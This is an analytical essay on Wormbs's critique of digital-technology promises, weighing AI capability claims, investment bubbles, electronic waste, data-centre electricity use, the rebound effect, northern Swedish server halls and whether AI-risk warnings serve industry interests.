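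In *Tänkande maskiner*, Häggström gives examples of AI capability that go well beyond advertising. Biologists had often treated predicting the three-dimensional shape of a single protein from its amino acid sequence as a major advance. In 2022 Google's subsidiary DeepMind published a catalogue of structures that its program AlphaFold had predicted for more than 200 million sequences, including practically all known proteins.

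Language models also improved quickly. GPT-2, from 2019, tended to drift into absurdity after two or three paragraphs. A group at Microsoft Research led by the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck later asked an early version of GPT-4 to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and it did. The rhyme made it harder for the model to repeat a proof from its training data. Häggström grants that the group may have picked tasks that made the model look good, and he mentions that the computer scientist Konstantin Arkoudas argued that GPT-4 could not reason. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so that dispute is a poor guide to today's models.

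None of this refutes Wormbs, since she never predicted that AI would fail. But it means her 2022 sentence isn't an argument against a specific claim about what a model can do. Someone has to test that claim, regardless of what people use the concept to sell.

Claims about the economy are harder to test. Within a couple of months of its release, ChatGPT had gained users faster than any previous product in the history of the internet, but the number of users does not show how much they benefited. Häggström also retells a magazine report from April 2023 about young Americans who used AI and remote work to hold two or more full-time jobs at once. They could do so partly because their employers did not know how much time the tools saved. The workers kept the gain, and it would not have been visible in the finished work. A few cases like these cannot establish what AI does for a whole economy.

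The amount of money that investors put into AI is no better a measure of whether the gains have arrived. If Wormbs is right that beliefs steer investment, heavy spending shows how strong those beliefs are.

The investors may still be right, since companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

In the autumn of 2025, Lars Magnusson, an economic historian at Uppsala University, received many worried questions about whether AI was beneficial or a bubble about to burst. He replied in *Is AI a bubble that might burst?* (Magnusson, 2026) that crashes are hard to predict but that this is no reason to ignore the warning signs. AI could be both beneficial and a bubble, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works, though the people who wrote to him seem to have assumed it must be one or the other. Häggström's warning does not depend on whether AI is a bubble, since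 a system could become dangerous well before its owners make a profit.

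## Who gains from the promises and who bears the costs

Investors may wait years to learn whether AI is profitable, but the mines, factories and power stations behind it have immediate effects. Wormbs argues that talk of a weightless digital world hides these effects, and that most of them occur far from the customers who are promised a bright future by companies. She counts herself among those customers. In the first note to her 2022 essay, she says that by "we" she generally means the Western middle class, and that she belongs to the richest tenth of the world's people.

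### How the costs drop out of sight

Wormbs writes that digital technology resembles electricity because people see the consumption but not the distant production. They don't even know where companies store data or which route it takes, and expressions such as "the cloud" add to the impression that it is nowhere in particular. Replacing objects with files has a similar effect. Whether a tablet full of books is better for the environment than paper depends on how much its owner uses it and whether anyone recycles it, but it seems less wasteful because the bookshelf is gone.

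Wormbs's best example of harm that moved elsewhere is Silicon Valley. In the 1970s and 80s, the chip plants stood close to the research laboratories. The water nearby was poisonous, and workers suffered from diseases and miscarriages. New laws, press coverage and union campaigns helped change how the plants operated. Production later moved to places with low wages, where unions had little power or were illegal. Wormbs thinks the work there is still dangerous, though she gives no figures. The metals often come from China or Africa, where some of the miners are children. She adds that the waste does not end up in the kinds of places shown in Telenor's advertisements.

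People in California could put pressure on the plants because they lived next to them and had the support of newspapers and unions, whereas a phone buyer in Stockholm has little idea which factory to complain about.

### Phones and electronic waste

Wormbs cites a 2018 study by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi for the emissions of the iPhone 6, a phone from 2014. Making one emits greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as 50 to 80 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 kg for a year's normal use.

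On those figures, an owner who replaces the phone after two years causes 30 to 45 kg of emissions a year, counting both manufacture and use. Keeping it for four years cuts this to between 18 and 25 kg. The figures therefore support her advice to make phones last longer. That advice is harder to follow when the battery is nearly worn out after two years and advertisers tell customers they have a "right" to a new phone every other year.

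Wormbs writes that the world produced 53.6 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019, or 7.3 kg per person. At the time, the UN expected 74 million tonnes by 2030, according to United Nations University's *Global E-Waste Surging* (2020). *The global E-waste Monitor 2024* (2024), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and its training and research institute (UNITAR), gives higher figures of 62 million tonnes for 2022 and a forecast of 82 million for 2030. Geneva Environment Network's *International E-Waste Day 2026* (2026) still gives the 2022 total as the UN's latest.

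Documented recycling rose from 17 per cent of the waste in 2019 to 22 per cent in 2022. But total waste grew so much that the amount not documented as recycled still increased, from about 44 to 48 million tonnes.

These totals are a poor measure of digital technology's waste, however, because the UN counts every discarded product with a plug or a battery, including household appliances, toys and disposable vapes. Wormbs gives the 2019 figure in a passage about phones and old computer files, where a reader could easily mistake it for the waste from digital technology alone.

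Estimates of electronic waste from AI vary enormously. The Basel Action Network, an American group that campaigns against the trade in toxic waste, expects AI to make people retire 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes of equipment a year by 2030. Its *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026) puts that at 40 to 60 times the most widely cited academic projection. Most of the difference arises because the group counts more kinds of equipment. Servers and their racks make up only about 13 per cent of the mass of a data centre's equipment, so the group also counts cooling, batteries and power systems. It adds phones and computers that people replace early because of AI. The model starts from what the industry says it will build, so any exaggeration in those plans inflates the estimate.

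### Electricity and the rebound effect

Electricity is a larger part of the problem with AI than with a phone, because servers run day and night. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity demand. That is slightly more than Japan uses today, according to the IEA. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, also from the IEA, reports that data centres' use grew by 17 per cent that year, while all electricity use grew by 3 per cent. Electricity use in centres that specialise in AI grew by half.

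The growth came even though the energy needed for each task fell steeply. Wormbs discusses this pattern as the rebound effect, in which people use something more because it has become cheaper or easier to use, and so lose some or all of the efficiency gain.

Suppose people ask an AI model 1,000 questions a day and each answer uses 1 watt-hour, for a total of 1,000 watt-hours. Engineers then cut the energy per answer to a tenth. If people still ask 1,000 questions, the total falls to 100 watt-hours. If they ask 5,000 because the service is cheaper, the total is 500, and this rebound cancels 400 of the 900 watt-hours saved. At 10,000 questions, the saving is gone. Beyond that, the model uses more electricity than before the improvement, a result known as Jevons' paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient use of coal lowered prices and raised demand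 for coal.

A tenfold cut in energy per task is realistic, since the IEA estimates that it has recently fallen by at least that much each year. A simple text question now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. But people are also moving to tasks that use more energy, such as generating video or having an AI agent work through a long assignment, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer. In the example above, a hundred agent tasks, each using a hundred times the energy of a simple answer, would use 1,000 watt-hours, as much as all the questions did at the start.

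This looks like the pattern Wormbs describes, but only the extra use caused by efficiency counts as rebound. People also use AI more because the models can do more, and the IEA's totals don't show how much each cause contributes. A rebound also doesn't always cancel the whole saving. In Wormbs's example, an LED lamp uses half as much electricity, so people buy two and save nothing. With 5,000 questions to the AI model, more than half the saving would remain.

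### Spotify and the northern server halls

Calculations like these require data that companies often keep to themselves. Wormbs's example is the Swedish music service Spotify. She writes that nobody can work out whether streaming is more sustainable than CDs or radio, because the company will not disclose the necessary data, including its power consumption. Researchers have to rely on approximations. Her sources are a student thesis at KTH and a book about Spotify, both from 2019, so her complaint applies to the company as it was then.

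More openness would help but would not settle the matter. Wormbs also cites the sustainability researcher Tova Billstein and her colleagues, who found no agreement on how to measure the environmental effects of network traffic or on what to include. Two researchers with the same figures from Spotify could therefore reach different answers. The problem also affects AI, and the IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

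The digital world is easier to see in northern Sweden. Wormbs draws on the anthropologist Asta Vonderau, who has studied how the county of Norrbotten attracts server halls. The halls need cooling, so a cold region seems the natural place for them, and the north also has fossil-free power. Local politicians see the halls as a clean industry compared with the region's older, heavy and dirty ones. Wormbs sets this against a long history in which southern Sweden has mostly taken resources from the north.

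The politicians have a point, because a server that runs on fossil-free power causes lower emissions than the same server on a coal-fired grid. But manufacturing the server causes emissions wherever it is used, and a large data centre takes electricity that other users might want. The IEA finds that data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity.

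Wormbs also mentioned battery production in Skellefteå, which the region attracted with the same advantages. She left open whether the expansion would make people discuss digital technology in terms of resources, power and jobs. Northvolt, which built the battery factory, has since shown how insecure such jobs can be by filing for bankruptcy in March 2025. Server halls are a different kind of business, so Northvolt's failure is weak evidence of whether they will last, but it gives local politicians a reason to ask what a new plant will leave behind if its owner closes it.

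### Who profits from hope and fear

Promises about technology can bring influence as well as money. In June 2026 the Swedish think tank Tankesmedjan Tiden used Wormbs's idea of the digital imperative to make this point about AI. *Makten över framtiden* (2026) argues that whoever defines what seems inevitable sets the limits for political decisions and investments today. The application to AI is the think tank's, not Wormbs's.

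In June 2023, Adam Wickberg, her colleague at KTH, made the sharper accusation that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. They could benefit because a system that might threaten humanity must be very powerful, so a warning about it can also advertise it. Talk of a future catastrophe can also distract people from mines and power stations.

Wormbs does not appear to have argued this herself. She comes closest in *Livet med AI*, where she complains that interested parties often drive the discussion of new technology. She is speaking of technology in general there, and the hostile machines in her chapter come from films. She finds in the first two *Terminator* films the message that the defence industry developed AI but failed to build a system that protects people. She does not accuse companies of spreading the fear.

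Wickberg's "only" is hard to defend in 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He left two months before his shares were due to vest, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). He may have gained attention, since his post had more than 115 million views, but that is a different interest from the one Wickberg describes.

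Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, had resigned that February. His letter is weaker evidence because, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, it dealt with several crises and with how hard it was to let values govern actions. Some of those who warn about AI have never worked for the companies. One is the mathematician Häggström (2025), whose *AI är mänsklighetens ödesfråga* calls AI the largest and most urgent of the great questions facing humanity.

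Other warnings do come from people with a stake in the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Wickberg's suspicion fits them better, since established companies might welcome rules that also hold back new rivals. It fits Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, less well. He put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said that his employer had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, statements that seem unlikely to work as advertising for the company.

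A warning from someone who profits can still be true. The profit motive gives listeners a reason to check the claim more carefully, but they still have to examine the systems themselves.

### Counting the benefits

Besides using electricity, AI can create extra work for people. Lina Rahm, a KTH researcher who commented on a draft of Wormbs's essay, has studied a library robot that was supposed to make children love books and practise reading aloud. The robot had an image of self-sufficiency but needed a lot of manual work. Rahm says that new tools often give teachers extra work, and that developers seldom ask teachers which tasks they would like to automate. In KTH's *A critical eye can make AI better* (2025), she adds that critical research "often has very little power over technological development".

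If Rahm is right, making people aware of the material costs, as Wormbs hopes to do, may change little. The Swedish radio plan suggests that criticism counts when it comes from bodies the government has to take seriously. Objections from the armed forces and other such bodies helped to stop the plan.

A large footprint does not by itself show that a technology isn't worth having. Hospitals use a great deal of electricity, and nobody proposes to close them for that reason. Wormbs writes that sustainability depends on how people produce, use and scrap a device, and that a computer is not sustainable just because it sits in its box. She does not reject digital technology over its footprint, but she says much less about its benefits, so her essay is little help in deciding which uses justify their footprint.

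The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, for example in running factories and power grids, could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final consumption. That equals roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. The saving is not certain, and companies would first need better data and more people with digital skills. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which might cancel the saving. Medical and scientific benefits can't be measured in units of energy, so this comparison leaves them out.

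Even if the total benefits outweigh the harms, the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. A better phone in Stockholm doesn't help a child working in a mine. Wormbs's argument is most convincing on this point, and it doesn't require anyone to give up the technology. ITU and UNITAR calculate that if countries collected and recycled 60 per cent of their electronic waste by 2030, the benefits, including lower health risks, would exceed the costs by more than 38 billion dollars.
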